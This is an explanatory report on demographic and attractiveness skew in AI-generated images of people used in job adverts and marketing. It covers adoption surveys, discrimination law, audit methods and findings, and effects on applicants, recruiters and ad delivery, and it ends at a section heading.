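# Demographic bias in generated images for recruitment and marketing: legal exposure and reputational harm

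## Generated people in job adverts and marketing: the background

An image generator is software that turns a written instruction, the prompt, into a picture. Employers and marketers often want pictures of people, such as an engineer at a workbench for a careers page or a family at breakfast for a cereal advert. The generator has to give each person a face with an apparent sex, age and skin colour, whether or not the prompt mentions them. A generator's default output is what it draws when the prompt does not state race, sex or age.

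Anti-discrimination law and advertising rules applied to pictures of people long before image generators existed. In the past, someone chose the people shown, whether a casting agent hiring models for a photo shoot or a designer picking one stock photograph from dozens. With a generator, an employer may well show an engineer as a young white man on its website without anyone having decided that he should be one. How far the lack of a decision helps the employer, legally or with the public, varies considerably from one rule to the next.

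### How a generated person reaches publication

In the simplest case, a recruiter with a vacancy for a maintenance technician prompts an image generator for a technician at work in a modern factory, picks one of the results and puts it above the advert. The recruiter may instead paste in the advert without describing a picture. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, did this with the full text of 114 real adverts from LinkedIn's Italian listings. They asked GPT-5, OpenAI's new model at the time, for a profile and a portrait of the ideal candidate for each. The instructions did not specify the candidate's gender or ask for a smile. The model produced 81 men and 33 women, and most of the women were smiling while most of the men were not.

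Buying a generated picture takes even less effort, because some stock libraries now sell ready-made pictures of generated people alongside photographs. Buyers see the picture but not the prompt, so they cannot know whether someone asked for the person's looks or the model produced them by default.

Editing starts from a real photograph, in which a designer might widen the background, swap a face or add a colleague to make a team look bigger. This is more common in advertising than generating a whole image. In IPA's *The hard stats on where the industry stands with AI*, a piece on British advertising in 2026, the consultant Jeremy Pounder says that most current uses adapt existing material and that consumers cannot see many of the changes.

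Advertising platforms can also generate the images. The IPA piece describes a growing role for the creative tools of Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok. Digiday, a trade publication, describes Amazon's AI Creative Studio, in which an advertiser designs image and video adverts and runs them across Amazon's own advertising space. Some platform tools also alter a picture after the advertiser has uploaded it, so the public may see a version that nobody at the advertiser's company has looked at.

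Many marketing departments feed their material into automated systems, so a picture may be used in more than one place, however it was obtained. MarTech's *Risks of AI-generated creative* points out that one flaw can then spread across adverts, emails, product pages and localised campaigns before anyone catches it.

### How common it is

The most useful figures for marketing come from Advertiser Perceptions' *AI and Ad Creative* (2026), because the research firm sets out its method. It interviewed 303 people online between 2 and 12 January 2026. All of them worked in the United States, had a say in where advertising money went, and expected a budget of at least $1 million over the next twelve months. Of these, 63% already used AI in their own or their clients' adverts, and another 28% planned to. Among the 190 users, 74% enhanced existing material and 38% generated complete pieces of advertising.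 Static images were among the most common uses, at 72%, level with text and video.

The 38% is a share of the users. About 24% of all 303 big spenders were generating complete pieces of advertising at the start of 2026. This figure doesn't measure how many were generating images of people, since an asset could also be a slogan or a picture of a shoe.

The use of generative AI in digital video advertising is still growing, though perhaps more slowly than the trade expected. IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), a July release from the American trade association for online advertising, reports that nearly two in three buyers of digital video adverts use generative AI to make them, up from half in 2025. The association expects a third of these buyers' adverts to involve the technology in 2026. A year earlier it had forecast 39%, according to EMARKETER's *Nearly 40% of video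 ads will use genAI by 2026, says IAB* (2025), although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Ordinary firms are some way behind the advertising trade in using AI to create images. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that 16% of businesses with ten or more employees were using AI to create visual content in June 2026. The figure is 14% when the smallest firms are included. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that this is up 11 percentage points since September 2023, which implies a starting figure of about 3%. Only about a quarter of the businesses ONS approached replied, and the survey leaves out finance, public administration, and publicly provided health and education, which hire a great many people. In the European Union, 9.5% of enterprises used AI to generate pictures, video or audio in 2025, according to Eurostat data cited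 in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, reports on AI of every kind, which 20.2% of Irish enterprises and 57.7% of the large ones used that year.

ONS has a reasonable explanation for why these surveys differ so much. Surveys that ask senior executives whether the firm uses any AI produce higher figures (71% of UK firms in one case) than surveys that ask about direct use of particular technologies. Staff also use AI tools on their own initiative. In the same month that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees reported using AI, 55% of employees in Great Britain reported using it for work or education. A recruiter who makes a picture for the company's website with a free chatbot could easily be missing from the business figures.

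Figures for hiring are vaguer because they don't isolate the use of generated pictures. SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed them in December 2025 and put the use of AI in recruiting at 27%. (Its report gives the sample as 1,908 people in the text and 1,722 in the note on method.) iHire (2025), a recruitment company, found a similar rate of 25.9% among 529 American employers, up from 4.9% two years before. Their most common use was writing job adverts, at 73.0%. The use of generated pictures could be higher than either survey's overall percentage, because in many companies the marketing department makes the careers page, not the recruiters. Generated people seem to be routine now in large-scale advertising and at least plausible in any job advert, but a more exact figure for job adverts would be guesswork.

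### The legal terms

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age. A garage may not reject a mechanic for being a woman, though it may generally reject her for having no experience with engines, which is not a protected characteristic. The list varies somewhat by country.

Direct discrimination (in American usage, disparate treatment) means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a garage rejects a mechanic because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) means applying a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a security firm that requires every guard to be at least 180 centimetres tall excludes far more women than men, so it would have to show that the work requires that height.

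These prohibitions apply to every stage of employment, starting, as Ullasci and colleagues note, with the job advert. But a picture does not fit either definition easily, because it does not reject anyone or set a requirement. This is one reason some statutes have separate wording for adverts.

A synthetic person is a realistic, software-generated human figure that does not depict a real individual, such as a generated receptionist on a careers page. The term excludes a fake video of a famous actor and a photograph of a real employee with a new background, because both depict real people. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) draws a similar line for "synthetic performers" in advertising, confining the term to figures "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

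A generated person has no actual race, sex or age, only an appearance from which viewers infer them. Someone who describes a generated engineer as a white man of thirty is interpreting the picture, and another viewer may occasionally interpret it differently.

### What an organisation can lose

A regulator may investigate an organisation and then negotiate a settlement, seek a penalty or order it to withdraw the advert. New York's synthetic performer law is a small, clear example. It requires businesses that advertise goods or services to disclose a synthetic performer when they know an advert contains one, and the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Neumann (2026), in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, gives 9 June 2026 as the date the law takes effect and notes that it applies to any advert distributed in the state. The Act does not give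 viewers a right to sue under it.

A private claim must come from someone with a grievance of their own, whereas a regulator can often act without one. For example, a 55-year-old woman who did not get an engineering job might sue for age and sex discrimination and use the careers page alongside her other evidence. The employer would face compensation if it lost and may well face legal costs even if it won, and many employers settle.

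A company can suffer reputational damage without breaking the law, for example when customers complain, applicants look elsewhere or a newspaper publishes the picture. This damage also usually arrives first, since criticism appears within minutes while legal disputes take months to emerge, according to MarTech. Part of the risk comes from using generative AI at all, whoever the picture shows. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,539 American consumers, and half said they would prefer to give their business to brands that don't use generative AI in advertising and other public content. In Britain, according to the IPA piece, consumers are moderately concerned about AI-generated advertising but more resistant when the people in it are wholly synthetic.

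These are survey answers, and people who state such a preference do not necessarily shop by it. They do suggest that some viewers already object to the use of generated people to depict a workforce, so a demographically skewed set gives them a second complaint. Either legal or reputational loss can also occur without the other. A company may pay a modest penalty that no customer hears about, or get a week of bad press over an advert that was lawful everywhere it ran.

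### Publishing a picture and screening an applicant

Much of the worry about AI in hiring concerns screening tools, which sort applications, rather than image generators. SHRM lists résumé parsing and matching candidates to jobs among the uses of AI it found. If a screening tool marks women down, specific women lose interviews, and an investigator can in principle check this by examining the scores.

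A published picture goes out before there are any applicants, so nobody is scored, and any harm depends on how viewers respond. Someone may see a page of young men and not apply, or a manager's idea of what an engineer looks like may become slightly more fixed. This harm is more diffuse than harm from scoring candidates and much harder to prove, since people who never apply leave no record. Ullasci and colleagues also distinguish between sorting candidates and creating content that defines who is ideal for a role, and their experiment shows how close the two can be. A recruiter who put one of their 114 portraits on a careers page would be publishing a picture, but if the recruiter also compared real applicants against the profile that came with it, that would be screening and would carry the corresponding legal duties.

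### The example campaign

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. An employer hires in New York, London and Dublin, and over a year it publishes 40 generated pictures in its recruitment material. The pictures appear in all three cities, so they come under American, British and Irish law, and Irish law must comply with European Union law.

Twenty-four of the pictures show engineers and managers, all of whom appear to be white men under forty. The other 16 show cleaners and receptionists, nearly all of whom are women or people with darker skin. The prompts gave a job and a setting but did not mention race, sex or age.

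People inside the company could easily miss the pattern, because 24 pictures in a year is only two a month and each one is an unremarkable picture of a man at work. Somebody would have to lay all 40 side by side to see it. A critic or a claimant's lawyer would probably start with a comparison like that.

The example is deliberately extreme. If a generator drew a white man under forty for 90% of engineers or managers, and each picture were independent of the others, a set of 24 would show only such men about 8% of the time, since $0.9^{24} \approx 0.08$. The rate would have to be about 97% for an even chance of that result. Most real sets of pictures will be more mixed, with a woman or an older man somewhere among the engineers.

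## Demographic skew: what it is, how it is measured and how large it is now

Demographic skew is the gap between the mix of people in a set of generated pictures and a stated benchmark. For any one group it is a subtraction:

$$\text{skew} = \text{observed share} - \text{benchmark share}$$

The result is in percentage points, and a negative number means that the group appears less often in the pictures than in the benchmark. Suppose a generator draws 100 engineers and 20 of them look like women. Whether women are over- or underrepresented depends on the benchmark:

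| Benchmark | Women in the benchmark | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of men and women | 50% | −30 points |
| Engineers in the American workforce | 16% | +4 points |
| Local applicants for the firm's engineering jobs | 28% | −8 points |
| The firm's own engineers | 12% | +8 points |

The workforce figure comes from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 2023, as cited in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). The two figures for the firm are invented.

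Each benchmark has a weakness. Equal shares require no data, but few occupations are half women. National statistics describe the real workforce, but they also reflect any past discrimination that helped shape it. Local applicants are closer to the people an advert could reach, though the firm's earlier adverts may have influenced who applied. If a firm employs almost no women and uses its own staff as the benchmark, its images can match the benchmark while showing almost no women.

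The size of a skew also doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the research, reserves "bias" for measured disparities and calls a study a fairness study only if it also sets a pass-or-fail standard. By these definitions, the audits described here are studies of bias.

### How an audit works

An auditor writes prompts that name a job but no race, sex or age, and runs each one many times, because a generator produces a different picture on every run. Software or human raters then label the apparent sex and race of each person, and the auditor compares each group's share with a benchmark. Gupta and Brown used five wordings for each job, such as "a headshot of a" followed by the occupation, and made 20 pictures per wording with each generator, or 100 per job.

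A sample of 100 is fairly small. The usual 95% margin of error for a share $p$ in $n$ pictures is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 8 points either way for a 20% share in 100 pictures. An auditor who counts 20 women can therefore say only that the generator's underlying rate is probably between 12% and 28%. In the table above, the gap of 30 points is far outside the margin, while the other three are inside it or at its edge. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

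Labelling the pictures introduces further errors. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a free face-analysis program trained mostly on photographs of real people. One of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the program on the person's sex in 48, but a sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. If the program mislabels 4% of men and 4% of women, a generator that draws 5% women will appear to draw 8.6%, because more men are mislabelled as women than the reverse. Equal error rates therefore make an extreme skew look milder. A program that mostly mistook women for men would exaggerate a male skew instead.

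Race is harder to label than sex. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, had three AI models vote on the sex and ethnicity of people in generated videos and compared the results with human judgements of 400 videos. The models matched the human majority on sex in 99% of cases and on ethnicity in 83%. Audits also use different numbers of ethnic groups (seven in this study, four or six in others), so the shares of white people they report are only roughly comparable.

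Measuring skin colour can give a different answer from assigning race labels. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used DeepFace on pictures from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana), and the program labelled 96% of the people white. Balestri also measured their skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from pale to very dark. For the prompt "a person", 71% of the results were type III or darker. Many people with type III skin would count as white, and Balestri suspects that warm-toned makeup on the women darkened the measurements.

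### Pictures of people at work

Audits from 2023 found that Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download, and competing generators produced mostly images of white men across a wide range of occupations. They also found that the images matched old stereotypes more closely than they matched current workforces.

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, using four successive generations of the model to make 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations. Ten of the occupations were historically associated with men, such as pilot and mechanic, and ten with women, such as nurse and librarian. Across the 20 occupations, the American workforce averages almost exactly half women, but 76.4% of the people in the pictures looked like men.

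Averaged over all 20 occupations, the generators underrepresented women by 20 to 31 percentage points. Gupta and Brown's headline range is 20 to 46 points, but the 46-point figure applies only to SDXL, the third generation, and only to the ten jobs associated with women. For example, 31% of the hair stylists SDXL drew were women, compared with 92% of real ones. The gap cannot be this large in jobs dominated by men, because women's share of those jobs is already small. All the generators drew engineers as 96% or 97% men. Women are only 16% of real engineers, so the gap is 12 or 13 points, but the images still omit at least three-quarters of the women one would expect.

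The share of men was 77.0% in the first version, 77.3% and 81.0% in the next two, and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This last version produced more women as teachers and social workers, but its pilots were 98% men, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions. Newer versions also appeared more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but this finding is less certain because each wording had only 20 pictures per job, so the results would vary considerably by chance.

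White people made up 59.1% of the 8,000 pictures, and their share rose from 56.7% in the first generation to 62.0% in the last. Gupta and Brown did not compare these shares with the racial mix of each workforce, so the figures do not measure how far the pictures differ from reality.

A second audit, *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), initially seems to contradict the first. It compared 21,140 generated pictures covering 151 occupations with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The pictures came from Midjourney v6.1, DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev, with prompts in English and German. The audit found that the generators did not exaggerate the German workforce's sex differences overall. In technical and engineering work, every generator except Playground showed a smaller share of men than the official statistics.

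The two audits have only one generator in common, and their benchmarks differ in more than nationality. Klassert and colleagues compared broad sectors, whereas Gupta and Brown compared single occupations. A sector average can look accurate even when the figures for its individual jobs are very inaccurate, because too many women in one job can offset too few in another. An employer advertising for one kind of worker would therefore learn more from the comparison by occupation. Some of the German prompts also used feminine job titles, which may have raised the share of women. With the ordinary masculine titles, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground generated more than 80% men.

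Klassert and colleagues found that the racial mix of generated people depended heavily on the language of the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 68% of the people were white for English prompts and 97% for German ones. With Midjourney, the shares were 70% and 81%. A company that checks its prompts in English and then has its German office translate them could get a higher share of white people than it saw in its checks.

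### Current commercial systems

Most marketing departments use commercial services, whose makers publish little about default output. The fullest figures from a developer are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025. For prompts describing one person, such as "a doctor", 79% of the results were male and 67% white, compared with 86% and 90% for its predecessor, DALL·E 3. OpenAI acknowledged that the new generator still favoured men, and said the data did not imply a single correct balance.

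Gupta and Brown also tested GPT-image-1, OpenAI's model for developers, on five jobs. Men made up 80% of its programmers, compared with 97% to 100% for the Stable Diffusion versions, but all its construction workers were men. Because there were only 20 pictures per job, most of these figures have a margin of error of around 20 points.

Balestri tested later models from both companies, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each prompt combined the word "photorealistic" with "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone", and was run 400 times per model. Women made up 93.7% of the people in images from Google's Nano Banana, while men made up 70.6% in those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. About 96% of the people in each model's images were white. Their average apparent age was 26.5 for Google's model and 31.7 for OpenAI's, and few older people appeared.

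The sex of the people OpenAI's model drew depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "A human being" produced 99.2% men and "someone" produced 72.5% women, although a user might well treat the two as interchangeable. The results show that two leading products can have opposite defaults on sex and nearly the same default on race, so switching supplier may reverse the skew on sex without changing the skew on race. None of Balestri's prompts mentioned a job, so the results do not show that Nano Banana would draw female engineers.

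Video generators have similar problems. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* reports an apparent skew towards lighter skin when the prompt does not specify race. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) made 30 videos for each of 17 occupations with OpenAI's Sora. They converted the videos into numbers representing their content, then measured whether each occupation's videos were closer to videos of men or of women, and of white or of Black people. The results had a correlation with the real workforce of 0.93 for sex and 0.83 for race. A high correlation does not rule out skew, because a generator that doubled every real difference between occupations would still correlate perfectly with the workforce.

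These counts come from older models. OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.5, and Midjourney has reached version 8, two major versions after the one Klassert and colleagues audited. The older figures are a reason to test a current model, but they are a poor substitute for that test.

### Attractiveness

Generated people also tend to be better looking than real ones. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Most of their prompts specified race or nationality, sex and occupation, and none mentioned looks. They used software trained on human ratings of attractiveness to compare 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people. On both main automated measures, 24 of the 27 generators produced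 faces that scored higher than the photographs.

They also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the images on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated images to compare averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

Human raters found images from three newer commercial systems, Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana Pro and xAI's Grok Image, more attractive than photographs by 0.37 to 0.62 points, but Alvero and colleagues found no such advantage when they averaged the automated measures. From Midjourney version 6 to version 8, the attractiveness gap between generated images and photographs shrank by more than half on the automated measures but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings. The automated scores correlated only moderately with the human ratings, which are the better guide to how viewers will see a careers page.

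Automated attractiveness scores also varied by race. On average across the measures, faces from prompts for white people scored highest and those from prompts for Nigerian people lowest. The top group differed between measures, but the Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces were in the bottom three places on all of them.

An obvious objection is that the scoring software may itself favour white faces. Alvero and colleagues tested this by applying it to real photographs, where the gap between white and Black faces was much smaller. On their primary measure it was 0.23 points in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. The software may have some bias, but a constant preference for white faces would not explain the difference. A company could therefore correct the racial mix of its pictures exactly and still show some groups less flatteringly than others. (The same paper includes a hiring experiment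 on how seeing such faces affects judgements of real candidates.)

### Where the skew comes from

A generator learns from enormous numbers of captioned pictures. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, it will tend to draw a man for that word. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that a caption may not mention that someone is white, because people often treat whiteness as the default. A generator trained on such captions could learn to draw a white person whenever the prompt doesn't mention race.

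Developers then filter the pictures. Taylor and colleagues studied a program that scores pictures for beauty and was used to help select the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Pictures with captions mentioning women were more likely to get a high score, and those mentioning men were more likely to fall below the cut-off. Stable Diffusion still draws mostly men when it depicts people at work. One plausible explanation is that the number of women in the data matters less than what they are doing in the pictures.

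Many developers adjust a trained model towards pictures that people prefer, a step called preference tuning. Cai and colleagues compared two tuned open video generators with the models they came from. For prompts that gave a person's ethnicity and an activity but no sex, the share of men rose from about 74% to 76% in one pair and from 88% to 92% in the other. Tuning therefore seems to have added modestly to an already large skew towards men. The share of white people rose slightly in one pair and fell in the other.

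Some services also have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator, and the new version may specify a race or sex that the user did not. This might help to explain why findings about DALL·E 3 differ so much. OpenAI found that 90% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were white, while Klassert and colleagues found 43% for English prompts. They used different prompts and labelling methods, which could also account for much of the gap. Balestri suggests that Google's strong female default may come from an overcorrection for male bias, but could not check this from outside the company.

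*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes research on the risk that generated pictures become training data for later models and reinforce the existing demographic skew. Pictures on careers pages could enter training data this way, because the pages are public and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available internet data among the model's training sources.

### What happens when the pictures add up

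A skew quickly becomes visible as an organisation publishes more pictures. If each picture independently shows a woman with probability $p$, a set of $n$ pictures shows no women with probability $(1-p)^n$.

Gupta and Brown put women at 46% of American cleaners, an uncertain figure because it combines janitors with housekeepers. At that rate, a set of ten pictures of cleaners would have about a 0.2% chance of showing no women. In images from the second version of Stable Diffusion, 20% of cleaners were women, which raises the chance to about 11%. At 5%, slightly above the rate for engineers, the chance is about 60%, nearly 300 times as high as at 46%.

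Averages across many prompts understate the risk. When prompts described one person, OpenAI's GPT-4o generator drew a woman 21% of the time. If every prompt had the same 21% chance of producing a woman, only about 1% of prompts would give the same sex 20 times in a row, but 54% did in OpenAI's test. Some prompts must therefore produce one sex almost every time, while others produce a mixture.

Suppose half of a company's prompts never produce a woman and the other half produce one 42% of the time. The average is still 21%. But if the company picks one of these prompts at random and makes ten pictures with it, the chance of getting no women is about 50%, compared with 9% if every prompt had the average rate. A recruiter who reuses one prompt all year runs the same kind of risk. Prompts for groups of people carried less risk in OpenAI's test, where each produced both men and women over 20 tries.

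In the example campaign, all 24 pictures of engineers and managers show men. If all 24 were engineers, Stable Diffusion, which generates men 96% or 97% of the time for that job, would produce an all-male set between 38% and 48% of the time. A generator that matched the American engineering workforce, which is 16% women, would do so only about 1.5% of the time. These figures consider only sex, and requiring every man to also be white and under forty would lower both probabilities.

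The formula also assumes that nobody intervenes between the generator and the careers page. But a designer often chooses one picture from several, or uses an earlier favourite as the model for the next. If the designer prefers people who look most like the engineers already on the page, the published set will be more skewed than the generator's output. A designer who notices the pattern can just as easily reduce the skew by choosing a picture of a woman.

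## What skewed pictures do to applicants, recruiters and advert delivery

A skewed set of pictures could affect who gets a job by discouraging some people from applying, changing how recruiters judge applicants, or changing which audience an advertising platform shows the advert to. Most legal and commercial arguments about such pictures depend on at least one of these effects being real. The evidence is stronger for race than for sex, and much of it measures something short of an actual application.

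### How applicants react

Researchers tested reactions to the people in recruitment adverts long before image generators existed. Perkins, Thomas and Taylor (2000), in *Advertising and recruitment*, varied the racial mix of the employees shown and asked job seekers how attractive they found the organisation and how well they would fit in. They expected job seekers' answers to depend on their own race, and found mixed support for their predictions.

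*Reactions to diversity in recruitment advertising* (Avery, 2003) found a clearer pattern in an experiment with 273 Black and white university students. The adverts varied in racial diversity at two levels of the company, one of them supervisory. White students found the company about equally attractive whichever advert they saw. Black students found it more attractive when the advert showed diversity, but only if that included supervisors. Reactions also depended on how open the viewer was to racial diversity.

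In Avery's experiment, diversity confined to lower-level jobs did not make the company more attractive to Black viewers. The example campaign has the same pattern, since people with darker skin appear as cleaners and receptionists while every engineer and manager appears to be white. Someone who counted faces across all 40 pictures without noting their jobs might call the set reasonably diverse.

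Avery, Hernandez and Hebl (2004), in *Who's Watching the Race?*, gave 194 people in three field settings recruitment literature that differed in the race of the company representative pictured. Black and Hispanic participants were more attracted to the company when the representative was from a minority, while white participants' reactions did not change. Minority participants' sense of similarity to the representative statistically accounted for the whole effect. This fits the idea that viewers look for a sign that someone like them works there.

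These two experiments suggest that an all-white set of pictures reduces minority applicants' interest in a company without increasing white applicants' interest. The lack of any effect on white viewers is uncertain, because dividing 194 or 273 people by race and by version of the advert leaves small groups, in which a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. A later study of recruitment websites, described in The Psychologist, found that signs of diversity held the interest of both Black and white applicants and helped them remember more of what they read. That study measured attention and memory, while Avery's measured ratings of attractiveness, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

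The evidence on sex is much less direct than the evidence on race. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) cite research showing that stereotyped job adverts discourage people who do not fit the stereotype, but the two studies, from 1973 and 2011, tested wording, not pictures. They also cite an experiment in which female students performed better after seeing science textbook pictures that ran against the stereotype. Twenty-four pictures of male engineers and managers would plausibly put some women off applying.

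Customers' reactions are even harder to predict. In *Diversity in Advertising in Times of Racial Unrest*, Hartmann, Netzer and Zalta describe the research on diversity in marketing as inconclusive and mostly confined to laboratories, with one or a few adverts tested at a single point in time. Some studies found that Black and white consumers each preferred models of their own race, while others found a different pattern among white consumers.

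### How recruiters judge real candidates

Pictures may also influence people who assess applications. Alvero and colleagues, whose audit found that generated faces tend to be better looking than real ones, tested this in an experiment with 570 American adults. They preregistered the experiment, fixing its design and main analyses before collecting the data. The participants, who were not necessarily recruiters, assessed applicants for a job as a customer success associate.

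Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which gave a measure of how strict each person was. They then rated 20 more profiles, with the same written qualifications for every group. On eight of these profiles, one group saw unmodified photographs of real people, another saw retouched versions of the same photographs, and a third saw generated faces. The other 12, mixed in among the eight, showed real candidates and were identical for everyone.

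The participants who saw generated faces gave the 12 real candidates lower ratings:

| Judgement of the 12 real candidates | After real photographs | After retouched photographs | After generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| Advanced to interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |

After adjusting for strictness, Alvero and colleagues estimated the effect of generated faces at 0.15 points on hireability and 0.17 points on trustworthiness. Generated faces also led to about five fewer interviews for every 100 candidates. All three effects were statistically significant, though those on hireability and interviews only narrowly (p = 0.042 and 0.037). Retouching had no detectable effect on any of the three outcomes.

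The experiment's comparison with retouching can't establish that generated faces are harmful because they are generated. Alvero and colleagues deliberately picked eight very attractive generated faces, rated 5.75 out of 7 on average, against 2.99 for the real ones. The retouching only smoothed and brightened the skin, so it was a much weaker intervention. The generated and real faces also differed in their racial and national mix. In a separate test, people correctly identified these eight faces as generated 79% of the time, so some participants in the hiring experiment may have been reacting to faces they recognised as fake.

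The results are also hard to apply to an employer because the generated faces appeared as rival applicants, in the same sitting as the real ones. A recruiter may instead have seen a generated engineer on the careers page a week earlier. The effect in the table is an average over all 12 real candidates, so it does not show a difference between groups, which is what discrimination law is concerned with. If a picture lowers every candidate's rating equally, fewer people get interviews but no group loses out to another.

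Alvero and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Guilbeault and others as evidence that online images can amplify gender bias more than text does and can shape viewers' beliefs. An effect on beliefs does not establish that a manager who comes to picture engineers as men then rejects more women.

### How a platform chooses who sees an advert

Advert delivery is a platform's automated choice of which users see an advert, within the audience the advertiser allowed. It matters for paid adverts on services such as Facebook but not for a careers page, which anyone can open. Kaplan and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

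1. The employer uploads a picture and text, chooses an audience, and sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks.
2. Each time someone in that audience is about to see an advert, the platform holds an instant auction among all the adverts aimed at that person.
3. The platform bids on the employer's behalf and calculates a total value for each advert.
4. The advert with the highest total value wins, and the person sees it.

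On Facebook, the calculation is

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a particular user will do what the advertiser wants. Suppose the bid is $1, the quality score is zero and the best rival advert is worth 1.5 cents. If the platform predicts a 2% chance that one user will click, the job advert is worth 2 cents and wins, so that user sees it. If the platform predicts a 1% chance for another user, the advert is worth only 1 cent and that user sees the rival advert instead.

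The platform makes these predictions with machine learning. If Black users have clicked more often on adverts showing Black people, a system trained on those clicks could predict the same for a new advert featuring a Black person and show it to more Black users, even if nobody instructed the system to consider race.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran Facebook adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics with the same bidding strategy and an audience chosen without regard to gender, then swapped the pictures between the two. They found strong signs that the picture affected which users saw the advert. The skew was there from the start, before people had begun to view or click on the advert, so Facebook was apparently predicting reactions from its content, not just learning from how people responded. The researchers acknowledge that people outside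 the company don't know exactly how it uses pictures.

### Tests with synthetic faces

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the apparent race, sex and age of the person pictured in a Facebook advert affected who saw it. They ran sets of adverts that were identical except for the picture, with the same budget and over the same 24 hours. They drew the target audience from voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

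Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advert, but it does report the state where each person saw it, so the researchers used state to infer race. They targeted one copy of each advert at white voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina, and a second copy at Black voters in Florida and white voters in North Carolina. For each copy, the state therefore showed the viewer's race.

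The researchers first used 100 stock photographs. Because photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, they then used StyleGAN 2, an early face generator, to make versions of the same synthetic person that looked Black or white, male or female, older or younger, with little else changed. Finally, they placed adult synthetic faces on workplace backgrounds and used the images to advertise 11 real kinds of job, from doctor to janitor.

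| Test | Black share of audience, white person pictured | Black share of audience, Black person pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Stock photographs | 56% | 74% |
| Synthetic adult faces | 50% | 81% |
| Job adverts with synthetic faces | 56% | 66% |

The gap was smaller for job adverts, which are the most relevant test for employers. It averaged 10.5 percentage points but varied considerably. An advert for work in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 55% Black when it showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. The job itself also strongly influenced who saw the advert, so an employer who changes only the picture will not remove the whole skew.

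The results for sex were different. In the job adverts, a woman's face changed the share of women in the audience by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. In the more general tests, pictures of women reached more women only when the researchers excluded older users. With all ages included, Facebook showed pictures of younger women disproportionately to men over 55. A company that puts a young woman in an advert to reach young women could therefore reach a different audience.

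The age of the person pictured also affected who saw the advert. With stock photographs, 80.5% of the people shown an elderly person were 45 or over, compared with 70.5% of those shown an adult below middle age. The job adverts used only faces from this younger group, so they did not test whether picturing an older engineer would attract an older audience.

These results suggest that if the example campaign's employer used its pictures of white engineers in paid adverts, fewer Black people would see them. In the job test, an advert reaching 1,000 people would have reached about 662 Black users if it showed a Black face and 557, or 16% fewer, if it showed a white one. That audience was half Black by design, so the figures would be different for an ordinary advert. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the reduced reach compounds another problem, since earlier research suggests that Black users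 who do see such an advert are less likely to respond.

These tests covered only one platform and only Black and white faces. They date from spring 2022, before Facebook's owner, Meta, introduced the corrective system described below. A later audit, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), found that racial skew in Meta's delivery persisted after these tests, but it didn't repeat the test of faces. With neutral pictures and text, for-profit colleges' adverts went to a higher share of Black users than the paired adverts in all six experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in five. An employer could therefore get a skewed audience even with adverts that show no people.

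### The Dutch and French decisions

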